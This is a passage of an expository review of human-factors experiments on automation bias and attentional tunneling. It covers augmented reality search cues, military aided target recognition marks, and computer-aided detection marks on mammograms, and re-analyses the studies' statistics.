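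The last row of the table shows a better trade-off. A person who has a perfect cue and keeps searching for the 5.5 seconds it saved covers about as much of the scene as someone without a cue, in the same total time. If the cue narrows attention, the person will find fewer objects in those 5.5 seconds than the table suggests.

Making the cue worse on purpose would also be unsafe because people may keep depending on it. Wickens and Colcombe cite evidence that this can happen when an aid is less than about 75% reliable, even though people would do better to ignore it. They would then have a worse cue without the added caution it was meant to produce. Designers also cannot count on people to check a good cue, since Warden and colleagues later found that people more often blindly followed the most effective cue tested.

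The system can also show how likely each cue is to be correct, so that people know which cues to doubt. Wickens and Colcombe tried this by adding a middle alert level, an amber border or a spoken "traffic", for passes that were hard to judge. In the first experiment, the middle level made pilots respond to conflicts faster when the joystick task was easy and slower when the task was hard. Across both experiments, Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from three levels over two.

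The remaining option is to keep the cue accurate and require people to look around before they act on it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often there is something to find. If 7% of scenes contain an unmarked priority target, an extra 5.5 seconds per scene will reveal one in about every 29 scenes, or one per roughly 160 seconds of searching. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding an ambulance beside a parked launcher, but someone facing a launcher that is about to fire may not have the 5.5 seconds.

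## Searches with augmented reality cues since 2022

The arrow in the 2022 HoloLens experiment was always right, so Warden and colleagues could only suspect that some people followed it without checking the object. The group's 2023 experiment included wrong cues, which let them measure automation bias. Warden's 2024 dissertation tested for tunneling with similar cues by adding a priority target that the machine never cued. The effect of automation bias was much larger than that of tunneling.

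### When the arrow points to a look-alike

In 2023, Warden and colleagues had 56 students search a room of 48 objects built from toy blocks. Before each search, the headset displayed a picture of the target for five seconds. Participants then searched unaided or with one of three cues: an arrow or an overhead map like those in the 2022 experiment, or the picture of the target, which stayed in view but gave no location. The cues were always right for half of the participants and wrong on 17% of trials for the other half, who were told in the instructions that this could happen.

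On a wrong-cue trial, the room contained a look-alike instead of the target, and the arrow or map marked the look-alike. It differed from the target in two features, such as color and shape. The correct answer was to select a plain blue block that meant "not present".

Without a cue, people answered correctly on 65% of trials. With the arrow, they were correct on 89% of trials when the cue was right and 13% when it was wrong. With the picture, the figures were 80% and 43%. (Warden and colleagues also give the 43% figure as 57%, but only 43% fits their overall figure of 23% for the three cues when wrong.) Wrong map cues misled people about as often as wrong arrows did.

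The few people who rejected a wrong cue took much longer to answer.

| Average time on wrong-cue trials | Arrow | Map | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 11.3 s | 15.0 s | 37.6 s |
| Correct answer ("not present") | 41.0 s | 38.3 s | 52.1 s |

The times in the first row are similar to those with perfectly reliable cues, which suggests that people who accepted the look-alike hadn't noticed anything unusual. Weighting the two rows by how often each answer occurred gives an average of about 15 seconds for a wrong arrow and 44 seconds for a wrong picture.

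Warden and colleagues attribute the difference to how people confirmed the target. People with the arrow had to compare the marked object with their memory of the picture, while people with the picture could look back and forth between the picture and the object, which was slow. The arrow saved about 10 seconds per search, but people with the picture took longer than people with no cue.

They also conclude that the most effective cue misled people most, in line with the lumberjack analogy. The comparison is not quite fair, because the picture was never false. Even on a "wrong" trial it showed the real target, which was missing, whereas the arrow and map directed people to the look-alike. People searched faster with the arrow than with the map, but it misled them no more often. So the experiment is good evidence that people accept a wrong location, but weak evidence that a better cue makes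 them more likely to do so.

Some of the errors would also have occurred without a cue, because a look-alike can fool someone who finds it unaided. Warden and colleagues do not report how often that happened. They estimate it from the overall error rate in unaided searches, but the target was in the room in most of those searches.

Even an arrow that is wrong 17% of the time was worth having by the simplest measure. Accuracy with it averages 0.83 × 89% + 0.17 × 13%, or 76%, which is 11 points better than searching alone. If p is the proportion of cues that are right, people do as well with the arrow as without it when

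0.89p + 0.13(1 − p) = 0.65

which gives p = 0.68. That is close to the 70% that Warden cites as the reliability below which people do better alone. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, however. A soldier who fails to find a target can keep looking, but one who fires at a look-alike can't undo it.

### Three searches with wrong cues

The 2023 experiment had no uncued priority target. Warden added one, the explosive device, in three experiments where different students searched outdoor scenes. One used a wide monitor, and another used a HoloLens 2, which displayed both the scene and the cues. In the third, participants moved along a path through a virtual landscape.

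| | Monitor | HoloLens | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 47 | 33 | 40 |
| Objects in the scene | 12, 24 or 37 | 18 | 22 |
| Search time without and with a cue | 5.0 s, 3.2 s | 8.6 s, 4.5 s | 13.2 s, 9.0 s |
| Errors without and with a cue | 13%, 5% | 25%, 7% | 45%, 15% |

The times and errors are for the routine target. Cohen's d, which measures a difference in units of standard deviation, was 0.93 to 1.27 for the time saved. Values above 0.8 usually count as large.

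The cues included arrows, maps, highlights and a line from the center of the view to the target, alone or in pairs. Pairing a cue for the general direction with one for the exact spot helped most on the HoloLens, whose display covered only 43 degrees of a scene 158 degrees wide. People there took an average of 3.96 seconds with the pair and 4.78 seconds with an exact cue alone, because the exact cue didn't show them which way to turn. On the monitor and in virtual reality, where people could see more of the scene at once, they were no faster with the pair than with the exact cue alone.

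Each person used perfectly reliable cues for half of the session and cues that were wrong 17% of the time for the other half. Unlike in the 2023 study, the real target was always in the scene, so a person who rejected a wrong cue could still find it.

| Errors on the routine target | Monitor | HoloLens | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue right | 2.8% | 3.3% | 13.1% |
| No cue | 13.2% | 24.8% | 47.5% |
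| Cue wrong | 24.7% | 51.0% | 57.7% |

Warden measures automation bias by comparing incorrect cues with correct ones, which gives very large effects (d = 1.10, 1.42 and 1.64). Part of that difference comes from losing the help of a correct cue. Compared with no cue, an incorrect cue raised the error rate by about 11 percentage points on the monitor, 26 on the HoloLens and 10 in virtual reality.

The error rates also overstate how many people followed a wrong cue, because some people may have rejected it and then failed to find the target. If a fraction f of people accept the wrong object and the rest search as well as they would unaided, the total error rate is f + (1 − f)u, where u is the unaided error rate. Solving for f gives 13% on the monitor, 35% on the HoloLens and 19% in virtual reality. Warden concludes that automation bias was strongest in virtual reality and suggests that the realistic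 scene made people rely more on the cues. By this calculation, it was strongest on the HoloLens, and the high error rate in virtual reality mostly reflects how hard the search was.

On the HoloLens and in virtual reality, the best cue, the line, was not reliably more misleading than less effective single cues. With all three experiments combined, wrong pairs of cues produced slightly more errors than wrong single cues (d = 0.15, p = .02).

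### Did cues make people miss the device?

People using the monitor missed the explosive device 47.7% of the time when the routine target had a cue and 43.5% when it did not. People using the HoloLens missed it nearly two thirds of the time overall. Misses were somewhat more common with a cue in all three experiments, but the difference was not significant in any of them.

The pooled data from the three experiments cover 119 people and show a difference of about four percentage points (95% confidence interval from −1 to 10, d = 0.12, p = .14). This result is compatible with no tunneling or a modest amount, but not with a drop like the one in the nuclear device experiment, where reports fell from 72% to 53%. The two estimates differ by about 15 points, with a standard error of about six points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

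A difference in when trials ended could explain the gap. In 1998, a trial ended with the first report. In Warden's experiments, people could select two objects, and the trial continued until they pressed a separate key, so those who found the routine target first could still find the device. If the 1998 drop occurred mostly because finding the routine target first ended the trial, the drop should be smaller in Warden's experiments, and it was.

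Warden's comparison is also better controlled, because it used the same kinds of routine targets with and without cues, unlike the 1998 study with its tanks and soldiers. The instructions stated that the machine never cued explosive devices, so participants had no reason to assume that an unmarked scene was safe.

But the new experiments were poorly designed to detect a small effect. Each person saw a device on one trial in six for each type of cue, in each half of the session. In total, each person saw about 30 devices with a cue elsewhere in the scene on the monitor and HoloLens, and 22 in virtual reality, but only two devices without any cue. A person's miss rate without a cue could therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If people miss about half of the devices, almost all the uncertainty in the pooled result comes from those two trials. With ten uncued trials per person, the confidence interval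 would have been roughly half as wide, and a four-point difference would probably have been significant.

The pooled data had at least an 80% chance of revealing a difference only if it was about eight points or more. All three differences went the same way, which is only slight evidence for a real effect, since three coin tosses would all come up heads one time in eight.

Half of the cued trials came from the part of the session with unreliable cues, which may have reduced any tunneling by encouraging people to look around. Yeh and Wickens had found less tunneling with a cue that was right three times in four. The analysis also combined strong cues with weak ones, which may have reduced any measured tunneling. On the monitor, the line was the best single cue, and the miss rate for devices was about 11 percentage points higher with it than without a cue. The difference was close to significant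 (p = .067, 95% interval −1 to 23), but Warden made many comparisons, and the HoloLens results showed no sign that the line caused more tunneling than other cues.

The cue may also have helped people find the device by leading them to the right part of the scene. On the monitor, the device was always within about 17 centimeters of the routine target, or roughly 24 degrees of visual angle. People who selected the targets did so sooner when the routine target had a cue. If a cue brings people closer to the device and then narrows their attention, the two effects could partly cancel. On the HoloLens, about three other objects lay between the device and the routine target, so the cue should have helped less and tunneling should have been easier to see. Tunneling was no easier to see there, although with 33 people the experiment could have missed it.

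The large drop in 1998 probably depended heavily on the method used, and a cue by itself probably increases misses only slightly or not at all. This conclusion applies to students who know that a device may appear and have unlimited time. It provides little evidence about people under fire, or about priority targets that nobody has mentioned.

People missed many devices even without a cue, which may be the more worrying result. They had studied pictures of the devices, knew the devices took precedence, and could search for as long as they liked. But most of the time they had to look for only one object, and they had been told to be fast as well as accurate, so many probably stopped once they had found it.

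### Which error costs more

In these experiments, wrong cues did more harm than tunneling. A wrong cue added 10 to 26 errors per 100 trials on which it appeared, while cueing the routine target, rightly or wrongly, added perhaps four missed explosive devices per 100 trials with a device. Wrong cues were about half as common as devices overall, because devices appeared on 17% of trials throughout the session and wrong cues appeared at that rate only in the half with unreliable cues.

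Outside the laboratory the gap could be much wider. Suppose detection software is wrong in 1% of scenes and a priority target is present in 10%. In 1,000 scenes, 10 wrong cues would cause one to three extra errors, and if the pooled estimate is right, people would miss four more of the 100 priority targets. So as software becomes more accurate, tunneling could become the more common cause of error even if its effect on each search is small. The consequences also differ, since people who accept a wrong cue may fire at the wrong object, while those who miss a priority target may fail to see someone beside the correct object.

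### Several targets in a full circle

A cue that moves to another target after each find can also keep a search going. Kelley, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Cueing While Visually Searching a 360 Degree Environment*, tested such a cue in virtual reality with 19 people. The participants stood among buildings with 70 windows and doorways. In each search, 10 of these held a target figure and 20 held distractors, some dressed almost like the target. Participants did not know how many targets there were. They marked each one they found and ended the search when they thought they had found them all.

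Kelley and colleagues compared searches cued by a line, a wedge or a three-dimensional arrow with searches that had no cue. The cue pointed to one target at a time, starting with any already in view, then any in front of the person, then any behind. Once the person marked a target, the cue moved to the next.

| | No cue | Line | Wedge | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole search | 33.9 s | 26.5 s | 28.2 s | 29.3 s |
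| Accuracy | 95.1% | 99.5% | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| Mental effort (1 to 9) | 5.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

All three cues improved accuracy, but only the line reliably shortened the whole search. The arrow showed a direction but not the exact spot, and people could find it hard to tell whether it pointed ahead of or behind them. The cues saved much less time than they did with a single target, partly because marking the ten targets took time with or without a cue.

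The cue also gave people information that no real detector could guarantee. Because it was always right and covered every target, participants could reasonably conclude that the search was over when it stopped pointing to new ones. People without a cue had to decide for themselves when they had looked enough. If real software stopped pointing to new targets, it might have missed some.

The machine cued every target, so the experiment can't measure tunneling, but its head-movement data are relevant. People moved their heads almost 12 meters per search without a cue and between seven and eight meters with one. Kelley and colleagues saw people duck, lean and step sideways to look behind obstacles when they had no cue, but rarely when they had one. The cue made these movements unnecessary for finding the targets, but without them an unmarked person behind a wall would have been harder to find,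 even for someone whose attention was not fixed on the cue.

### Cues that interrupt tunneling

If people neglect something a system can detect, a cue can direct them to it. Peillard and colleagues tried this with 18 people managing a simulated swarm of drones on a 75-inch touchscreen. Ten discs representing drones moved around the middle of the screen. When one turned green, the participant had to tap it and align a slider within 15 seconds. Meanwhile, small alerts lit up in the corners, and the participant had five seconds to tap each one.

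The scoring gave participants a reason to attend to the alerts. They lost five points for missing an alert but gained or lost only one on a drone task. Responding to an alert also took a single tap, so someone who noticed one had little reason to ignore it. The experiment fits Wickens's definition of tunneling more closely than most do, because participants knew the stated penalty for neglecting the alerts.

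Participants wore a Magic Leap 2, another see-through headset. In one condition, it showed a small map of the screen at the right of the view, with a dot that changed color when an alert was active. In another, it showed a red line from the center of the view to the alert, and in the third it showed nothing. Both cues significantly reduced missed alerts and mental workload, and responses were slightly faster with the line.

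The experiment doesn't show that participants had been tunneling. Peillard and colleagues did not track participants' eyes, so someone without a cue may have missed an alert because it was a faint glow at the edge of a large screen, or because several drones needed attention at once. A cue would help in either case, so the result is still useful in practice.

Peillard and colleagues review earlier attempts to break tunneling, some of which did not point to the neglected item. Dehais and colleagues briefly replaced the information a person was concentrating on with a message. Others covered the whole display with a translucent red-orange mask for 300 milliseconds. Both methods helped people detect alarms but interrupted the main task. Prinet tested a blinking red outline that warned people when they were spending too long on one task. It did not help, and it worsened performance on some tasks.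 A green outline around the task they should do next improved performance on some tasks, but neither outline helped people notice alarms elsewhere on the display.

These results suggest that telling people where to look works better than telling them that they have looked at one thing for too long. But a system can draw a line only to something it has detected. Peillard's program could track when each alert was active because it had created the alerts. Target recognition software that does not recognize ambulances can't draw a line to one. It could still hide its own target box briefly or prompt the operator to scan the rest of the picture, because neither requires detecting what the operator has missed.

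## Target marking tested with soldiers and military imagery

Warden's participants were students who did not have to decide whether to shoot. US and Canadian military researchers have tested software marks with soldiers, using simulated sensors and shooting decisions. These experiments are more like using a weapon sight, but they test tunneling less directly because the researchers did not report how often people overlooked an unmarked object that they had been told took priority. Most of the experiments measure only how much the marks help.

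### Boxes and soft highlights in a shooting task

Aided target recognition (AiTR) is the US Army's term for software that detects or classifies possible targets and marks them for a person. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, Gardony, Okano and colleagues (2022) tested two kinds of AiTR mark on 40 male soldiers wearing virtual reality headsets. Each soldier guarded an entry point while a figure in uniform walked toward it from 50 or 100 meters away. The soldier had to decide from the figure's camouflage alone whether to shoot it or let it pass. The camouflage blended a friendly pattern with an enemy one, ranging from only one pattern in the clearest uniforms to a 51%/49% mix in the hardest. About ten civilians were walking around in view at any time.

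The soldiers also had to report a civilian who appeared in one of four windows, between 12 and 31 degrees from the center of the view. On half the trials, the program showed the civilian only once the soldier was looking at the approaching figure. This tests tunneling more directly than most experiments in this field do, because it shows what people notice while they are looking at the marked object.

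Each soldier completed 24 trials with no marks, 24 with a yellow box around the figure and 24 with a soft yellow glow. Neither mark showed how confident the software was. The glow was meant to reduce tunneling, because a hard outline is highly salient and a fainter mark should leave unmarked objects a better chance of attracting attention. Gardony and colleagues cite work by Kneusel and Mozer, who found that people searched still images better with soft highlights than with hard ones.

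Almost none of the predicted benefits or harms appeared. The soldiers first looked at the figure within about 0.7 to 0.9 seconds of its appearance, and the marks did not make them faster. The marks also had no clear effect on how often the soldiers mistook friend for enemy. The soldiers reported the civilian in the window 87.5% of the time, and neither mark noticeably changed how often or how quickly they looked at the window or reported the civilian.

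After exclusions, the soldiers had roughly 670 chances to report a civilian with each display. If each chance counts as an independent observation, the margin of error on the difference in reporting rates between two displays is about 3.5 percentage points, so a drop of 19 points, like the one in the nuclear device experiment, would have been obvious.

But the civilian in the window was easy to notice. The figure kept moving and appeared on about 80% of trials, so the soldiers were expecting it. They reported it 72% of the time even when they never looked directly at it. The instructions gave it no priority over the approaching figure. Gardony and colleagues acknowledge that the second task may have become predictable. That would make the civilian more like the aircraft that pilots were waiting for in the HUD experiments than the jet on the runway.

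The marks were also nearly useless. To imitate the mistakes of real software, the program marked each civilian with a probability of one third, so three or four civilians in view usually had marks too. Only one mark in four or five was on the figure that mattered, and the soldiers knew that this figure would come from one of four places, so they had little reason to follow the marks. Because the marks didn't draw the soldiers' eyes to the target any sooner, they were unlikely to hold the soldiers' attention there, which makes the finding of no harm much less reassuring.

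In most of the few differences that appeared, the soft highlight did worse. With it, the soldiers reported 90% of the civilians who appeared on a timer but only 81% of those who appeared while the soldiers were looking at the figure. The other displays showed no reliable gap of this kind. The soft highlight was meant to prevent tunneling, but this gap is the experiment's only hint of it. The gap may be due to chance, since it is one of many comparisons.

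The soldiers also found the glow more frustrating, rating their frustration at 45 with it, 38 with the box and 36 with no marks. Those who found it more frustrating made more mistakes telling friend from enemy. Gardony and colleagues had given the glow a grainy texture to imitate the limited resolution of current headsets, and they suspect that it flickered as the figure moved. Several soldiers complained of eye discomfort. With the glow, the soldiers also spent more of their time looking at roads, buildings and sky. The result is therefore evidence against one way of drawing a soft highlight on a moving target, and a smoother glow might work better.

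The box slightly delayed the soldiers' decisions without reducing their errors. They let the figure come to within 25 meters on average before deciding, compared with about 27.5 meters with the glow or no mark.

### Marks that show how sure the machine is

A box around a possible target looks the same whether the software is 51% or 99% sure. A mark that shows the software's confidence might reduce tunneling, because people who see that the software is unsure have a reason to look for themselves. Gardony and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which graded marks reduced tunneling in a computer-aided detection task, modeled on software that marks suspicious spots in medical scans. They also warn that people often misread displays of probability.

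In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tried to avoid such misreadings. They kept the box around the approaching figure and placed a small gauge above it to show the software's estimated probability that the figure was an enemy. The gauge was either a bar that filled from 0 to 100% or a row of ten dots, eight of which filled for an estimate of 75%. People tend to understand "8 out of 10" better than a percentage. The gauge changed ten times a second, and the estimate jumped around less as the figure came closer and the software became more accurate. A soldier could judge the uncertainty from how much the gauge moved, without knowing any statistics.

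Thirty-six soldiers took part, and the analysis covers 29 of them. They saw a box alone, a box with the bar, and a box with the dots. To speed up decisions, the researchers also added points and a small chance that a trial would end early, for example because the enemy fired first. With these changes, the average decision time fell from 15.7 seconds in the 2022 experiment to 3.3 seconds, and errors on the clearest uniforms rose from about 7% to 27%. The two experiments differed in other ways, but most of the rise in errors probably came from haste.

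The gauges did not make the soldiers more accurate overall. The main finding is about figures in the clearest uniforms, and it depends on the type of mistake. The table gives the estimated share of wrong decisions.

| Soldier's decision | Box only | Box and bar | Box and dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Enemy", figure started near | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| "Friendly", figure started near | 34% | 27% | 28% |
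| "Enemy", figure started far away | 18% | 39% | 33% |
| "Friendly", figure started far away | 38% | 39% | 37% |

With the box alone, the soldiers were cautious about calling anyone an enemy and were usually right when they did. With a gauge, they remained cautious about near figures but not about far ones. Gardony and colleagues infer that the soldiers trusted their own eyes when they could see well and relied more on the software when they could not.

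That reading is plausible, but the experiment measured trust only through this change in errors. The same result could also be seen as a drawback. For distant figures, the table shows that the gauges roughly doubled the share of "enemy" decisions that were wrong, from 18% with the box alone to between 33% and 39%, and "friendly" decisions became no more accurate. In a real engagement, a wrong "enemy" decision means shooting at one's own side. The estimates are rough, with overlapping likely ranges of 6% to 34% for the box alone and 20% to 47% for the dots. The range printed for the bar does not contain its own estimate, so there must be a misprint.

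The timing may explain why the gauges did harm at a distance. The software's estimate was least accurate for distant figures, which may also be when the soldiers relied on the gauge most. The gauge was supposed to prevent this overreliance by jumping around when the estimate was poor, but the soldiers usually decided within a few seconds, so they may have seen only one or two readings and trusted them.

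Gardony and colleagues attribute the soldiers' caution to training against friendly fire. The 2022 results only partly fit this explanation. Soldiers in that experiment were also cautious with the clearest uniforms, but with blended ones they tended to call friendly figures enemies. A habit of avoiding friendly fire should have made them most cautious when they were in doubt.

The 2024 experiment can't show whether gauges reduce tunneling. The soldiers again watched the windows for a civilian, who no longer moved, but the paper reports no results for that task, and every condition included a box. A gauge might encourage someone to look elsewhere by showing uncertainty, but a moving bar above a figure's head is also one more thing to watch there, and it gives no information about an unmarked person nearby.

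### Marks a few degrees off the target

Errors in the sensor, the map or the headset can put a mark in the wrong place. The Army's night vision laboratory at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, has measured how much this matters. In *Simulating Augmented Reality Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Target Acquisition Tasks* (Graybeal, Nguyen and Du Bosq, 2019), 18 soldiers looked through a simulated infrared sensor at people standing in a 60-degree arc, one of whom held a rifle. The soldiers turned the sensor with realistic hand grips, zoomed in when needed, and had 90 seconds to put the aiming dot on the armed person.

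The soldiers had no help on some trials. On the others, one symbol on a compass-like ring showed which way to turn, and another marked the target, either exactly or with an error of 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees. Even marks that were 4 degrees off saved time at every range. At the longest range, where the soldiers could not see the rifle without zooming in, a mark that was 1 degree off saved 31 seconds and one that was 4 degrees off saved 23 seconds. The soldiers found 81% of the armed people at that range within the time limit when they had no marks, compared with all of them when the marks were exact.

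In *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*, Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with errors of 1, 3 and 5 degrees and varied how closely the people stood together. They analyzed data from 29 soldiers. The table gives the average time saved compared with searching unaided.

| Error of the mark | Close range | Intermediate range | Long range |
|---|---|---|---|
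| None | 4.5 s | 14.0 s | 21.2 s |
| 1 degree | 4.3 s | 13.4 s | 18.1 s |
| 3 degrees | 3.9 s | 11.9 s | 13.4 s |
| 5 degrees | 4.2 s | 10.6 s | 12.9 s |

The marks helped more in crowded scenes. At long range with people half a meter apart, the soldiers spent 49 seconds searching for the armed person unaided and 21 seconds with a perfect mark. With people 20 meters apart, the times were 30 and 16 seconds. In the most crowded scenes at long range, they found the armed person 39% of the time without a mark.

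At long range, the soldiers did much worse when the mark was off by 3 degrees than when it was off by 1 degree, but hardly any worse at 5 degrees than at 3. The width of the zoomed picture probably explains this. It covered 2.7 degrees, so a soldier who centered it on the mark could see 1.35 degrees to either side. A target 1 degree from the mark was still in the picture, but one 3 or 5 degrees away was outside it, so the soldier had to search. This may also be why these soldiers needed more precise marks than the participants in Yeh and colleagues' cue precision experiments, who had a wide view with no zoom and did only slightly worse when a cue was off by more than 7.5 degrees.

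The soldiers almost never designated the wrong person. In the 2019 experiment, a designation counted as correct only if it was nearer to the armed person than to anyone else. More than 99% of the designations made in time were correct at every range, even though a displaced mark was often over someone unarmed. In Warden's experiment with a look-alike, people given a wrong arrow answered correctly only 13% of the time. The soldiers had the advantage that the target was always present and its rifle was easy to distinguish once the sensor was zoomed in. Four in five marks were also displaced, so the soldiers quickly learned to treat a mark as a hint about where to start looking, which they would not learn from software that is nearly always precise.

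Neither experiment can measure tunneling, because each scene contained one target, which the software always tried to mark, and nothing else of importance. But the equipment shows how a person can miss something without any failure of attention. A zoomed picture 2.7 degrees wide covers less than a twentieth of the arc. A soldier searching unaided pans past many of the other people on the way to the target, whereas a soldier with an accurate mark turns straight to it, zooms in and can no longer see anyone else. If an unmarked person with a more dangerous weapon stood 10 degrees away, the soldier who had zoomed in would miss that person no matter how widely they spread their attention. Any sight with a narrow field of view creates the same problem, and a softer mark or a confidence gauge would not help, because the soldier would still have to zoom out to see the other person.

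### False marks and missing marks

Graybeal and colleagues varied the mark's position, whereas Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, varied how reliably software marked the targets. The participants, 83 students and 57 online workers rather than soldiers, searched still pictures of grassland and clicked on every tank they could find, with no time limit. The software placed a small picture of a tank above some of the objects. For half of the participants, its only errors were misses, which left some tanks unmarked. For the others, its only errors were false alarms, which marked houses as well as tanks. Its reliability ranged from 25% to 100%, and the participants knew that some versions were worse than others.

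False marks did more harm than missing ones. Even a few false marks made people overlook more tanks than they did with no marks at all, although every tank in those scenes was correctly marked. People with false marks were more than four times as likely to overlook a tank as people with missing marks, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. The effect was larger for distant tanks, which were harder to check. Missing marks never made people perform worse than they did unaided. When the software missed more tanks, people searched longer and found the tanks themselves.

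This conflicts with Wickens and Colcombe's conclusion that an alert prone to misses does more harm than one prone to false alarms. The tasks explain much of the difference. A pilot steering an aircraft takes silence to mean that the traffic map doesn't need checking, so a miss can go unnoticed. Monfort's participants had only the picture to look at, and they searched all of it anyway.

A flaw in the design probably exaggerates the harm of false marks. Each set of nine pictures contained 36 objects that counted toward the reliability figure. When the software's errors were misses, all 36 objects were tanks. When they were false alarms, marked houses replaced some of the tanks, leaving nine tanks and 27 marked houses at 25% reliability. Tanks therefore became rarer as reliability fell, and people tend to overlook rare things. People also spent less time on each picture as false marks increased.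 Monfort and colleagues concluded that they were giving up, which may be true of some, but they also had fewer tanks to click on.

The pictures with missing marks are the closest thing in the military research to a test of unmarked targets, because marked and unmarked tanks stood in the same scene. The unmarked tanks were no more important than the marked ones, and people were told to find them all. They did no worse than unaided, which is some evidence against strong tunneling, but the evidence is weakened because the published miss rate combines the two kinds of tank. The more reliable the marking, the less the combined rate reflects misses of unmarked tanks. If people find every marked tank at 25% reliability, where three quarters of the tanks are unmarked, they could overlook the unmarked ones a third more often than they would unaided before the combined rate showed any harm. At 85%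 reliability, only six of 36 tanks are unmarked, and people could overlook them six times as often.

The experiment also bears on the 70% reliability threshold that Warden cites. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, noted that this figure is an average across a wide variety of studies and needed testing in target search before being applied there. There was no single threshold in the 2018 experiment, where software that missed three tanks in four did no harm but software that made a modest number of false marks did.

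This matters because, according to Monfort and colleagues, sensors under development would let soldiers adjust how readily the software marks possible targets. A soldier who fears missing a threat has reason to choose the setting that marks the most. Based on these results, that setting could make the soldier overlook more real targets. The soldier might not notice, because participants trusted the two kinds of faulty software about equally. Monfort and colleagues recommend limiting how far users can turn the setting up.

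### What a mark tells people about identity

A mark can also be an unintended clue to whether someone is hostile. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) had 28 soldiers detect and identify human figures in a virtual environment by day and by night. The detection software was sometimes better at detecting hostile figures, sometimes better at detecting friendly ones and sometimes equally good at both.

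As an illustration, suppose a scene has equal numbers of hostile and friendly figures, and the software marks 90% of the hostile ones and 50% of the friendly ones. A marked figure then has a 64% chance (0.9/1.4) of being hostile, and an unmarked one has a 17% chance (0.1/0.6). Someone who knows these rates can use both the presence and the absence of a mark to judge whether a figure is hostile.

The marks helped the soldiers detect figures, particularly at night. The soldiers also shifted their decisions about marked figures in the direction of the software's bias, but by less than the odds justified. Reiner and colleagues suggest that telling soldiers about a known bias may help them identify people. But a soldier who learns from this that unmarked people are probably harmless may stop checking them, and in the example one unmarked figure in six is hostile.

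The soldiers were better at telling friend from enemy for marked figures than for unmarked ones. The marks may have helped with the marked figures or drawn attention away from the others, or the software may have tended to mark figures that were easier to see. Separating these explanations would require comparing unmarked figures with the same figures in an unaided search. The unmarked figures were ordinary targets that the software had failed to detect, so this was also not a test with a priority target.

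Greg Jamieson, one of the researchers, defended such aids in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, arguing that helping soldiers judge who is a target is also in civilians' interest. The night results support the claim that the aids help soldiers, since the marks helped most when soldiers could see least on their own. Any benefit to civilians depends on identification, and the marks' effect on identification varied with the software's bias.

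Target marks also influence experts. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested 12 professional analysts of synthetic aperture radar images, which are pictures of the ground made from radar echoes. The analysts found more real targets when the marking software was more reliable, but they also reported more false ones. Reliable marks made them readier to report a target, with little sign that they had become better at telling targets from anything else. The researchers did not report whether the analysts overlooked something more important.

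The targets in most of these experiments were also far more common than they would be in service. Graybeal's soldiers knew that every scene contained one armed person, and Gardony's knew that someone in uniform was always coming. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of naval operators who look for threats in sonar images of the sea floor, reports that it is not uncommon for them to inspect an entire set of data without finding any. Operators in such a search have little reason to expect anything in the unmarked parts of the picture.

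## Marks on medical images and overlays on windscreens

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer also spend most of their time on images with nothing to find. In Britain, about 0.86% of screening mammograms contain a cancer (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017, *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*). Many radiologists use computer-aided detection (CAD) software, whose marks on suspicious areas resemble target boxes on video. The mark and the scene share one screen, the software misses some targets, and the reader is responsible for whatever it leaves unmarked. However, an unmarked cancer is the same kind of target as a marked one, so the medical studies don't test what happens to a priority target that the software never marks.

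### Unmarked cancers in the laboratory

In *When and Why Might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (2012), Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe had 47 untrained people look for a letter T among Ls on a mottled background, and tracked their eye movements. For some participants, software marked 75% of the Ts and 10% of the Ls.

In the first of two experiments, the marks made people better overall at telling Ts from Ls. But people missed unmarked Ts more often than similar Ts in searches without marks (p < .001), and they looked at a smaller share of the picture. In the second experiment, the marks helped people identify a letter rather than locate it. People again looked at less of the picture, but they did not miss reliably more unmarked Ts. A narrower search is therefore a warning sign, but not proof, that people are missing more.

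Kunar and colleagues pasted a tumor into real mammograms of healthy breasts and asked 24 non-radiologists whether each image contained a cancer. Without marks on the images, people missed 0.7% of the cancers when half of the images had one, and 10.2% when only 2% did.

Another 24 people did the same search with simulated CAD, which drew a red box on some images. In the rare-cancer condition they saw 5,000 images, 100 of which showed a cancer. The box was on the cancer in 60 of these, elsewhere in 20, and absent in 20. The software also put boxes on 1,170 of the 4,900 healthy images. The experimenters told participants that the box would probably mark the cancer but might be absent or in the wrong place.

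Two more groups searched for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign, a task closer to a radiologist's job. One group had CAD and the other did not. The table gives the share of rare cancers that people missed.

| | One known cancer | Any of eight masses |
|---|---|---|
| No CAD in the experiment | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| CAD, box on the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| CAD, box elsewhere | 14.8% | 24.4% |
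| CAD, no box on this image | 25.8% | 16.3% |

In the search for one known cancer, people did worst when the software drew no box. A better explanation than tunneling is that they took the absence of a box as a sign that the image was healthy, since there was no mark to hold their attention. An image with a box had a 6.4% chance of containing a cancer (80 out of 1,250), while one without a box had a 0.5% chance (20 out of 3,750). Someone who had learned this had good reason to look only briefly at unboxed images. People with CAD took an average of 0.67 seconds to reject healthy unboxed images, compared with 0.93 seconds for healthy images in the experiment without CAD.

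Practice may explain part of that difference, because people using CAD saw five times as many images in the rare-cancer condition and the experimenters repeated the healthy ones. The comparison of miss rates has the same weakness, though 25.8% is well above 10.2% (p = .01). The increase from 10.2% to 14.8% when the box was elsewhere could be due to chance.

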